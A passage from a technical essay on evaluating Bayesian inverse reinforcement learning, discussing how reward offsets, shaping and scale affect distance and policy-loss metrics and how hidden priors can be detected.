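Ramachandran and Amir scored their method partly by the Euclidean distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. This distance includes any error in the offset. If the true rewards are independent standard Gaussians and unlimited data have determined every difference between them, as in the ten-state task, the remaining root-mean-square distance depends only on how the method sets the offset.

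| Inferred rewards have zero at | 10 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Their average | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint of the highest and lowest, as under a symmetric box | 1.4 | 8 |
| State 1 | 3.2 | 32 |

With 1,000 states, fixing the reward of state 1 at zero looks 32 times worse than setting the average reward to zero, even though both methods recover everything about the reward that behavior can reveal.

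This most weakens Ramachandran and Amir's finding, based on the distance, that a prior linking neighboring states works better in adventure games. Part of that advantage could come from a better guess at rewards that the demonstrations don't determine. Their comparison with Ng and Russell's algorithm is better supported because they also measured policy loss, in which offsets cancel.

Policy loss still depends on how the true rewards are chosen. In the Bayesian REX gridworlds, Brown and colleagues drew them uniformly from the L1 ball. With two optimal demonstrations, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had an average policy loss of 0.044 over 100 worlds. This average mostly reflects the kinds of reward that the L1 ball favors. Reporting the loss separately for rewards with one dominant feature and for rewards with evenly spread weights would show whether the method works for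 both kinds of demonstrator.

Drawing the true rewards from the prior makes the test even less informative about that prior. If the rest of the model is correct, the posterior's intervals then contain the true rewards at the stated rate on average, whatever the prior is, so the test can reveal a faulty sampler but not a hidden prior.

Reporting quantities that do not depend on the choice of representative also helps. For an endless task with unchanged transition probabilities, the table shows which summaries stay the same when every posterior sample gets its own offset, shaping potential or positive scale.

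| Summary | Own offset | Own potential | Own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one state's reward | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Variance of the difference between two states' rewards | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Policy loss | Same | Same | Changes |
| Policy loss divided by the optimal value | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Policy loss divided by the loss of a random policy | Same | Same | Same |
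| Probability that an action is optimal | Same | Same | Same |

Even the last two rows depend on how much prior weight each class receives, and a hidden prior can do real harm through those weights. The easiest way to find it is to run the sampler without data and look at these summaries. In the ten-state task, this would have revealed that state 1 has a prior probability of 1/512 of being the best state, and that the workshop paper's uncorrected L1 sampler hardly favors sparse rewards. Another check is to repeat the analysis with a different state's reward set to zero or with a different norm, much as Burgette and colleagues did with their six base categories.

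Simulated demonstrators can also expose a hidden prior, as long as the researcher draws their rewards from the unconstrained prior and applies the constraint only during inference. In the earlier example with two weights of variance 1 and 4, 70 percent of such demonstrators move along the second axis, while the prior truncated to the unit disk predicts 53 percent. If the researcher had also drawn the true weights from the truncated prior, both figures would have been 53 percent and the test would have missed the hidden prior.
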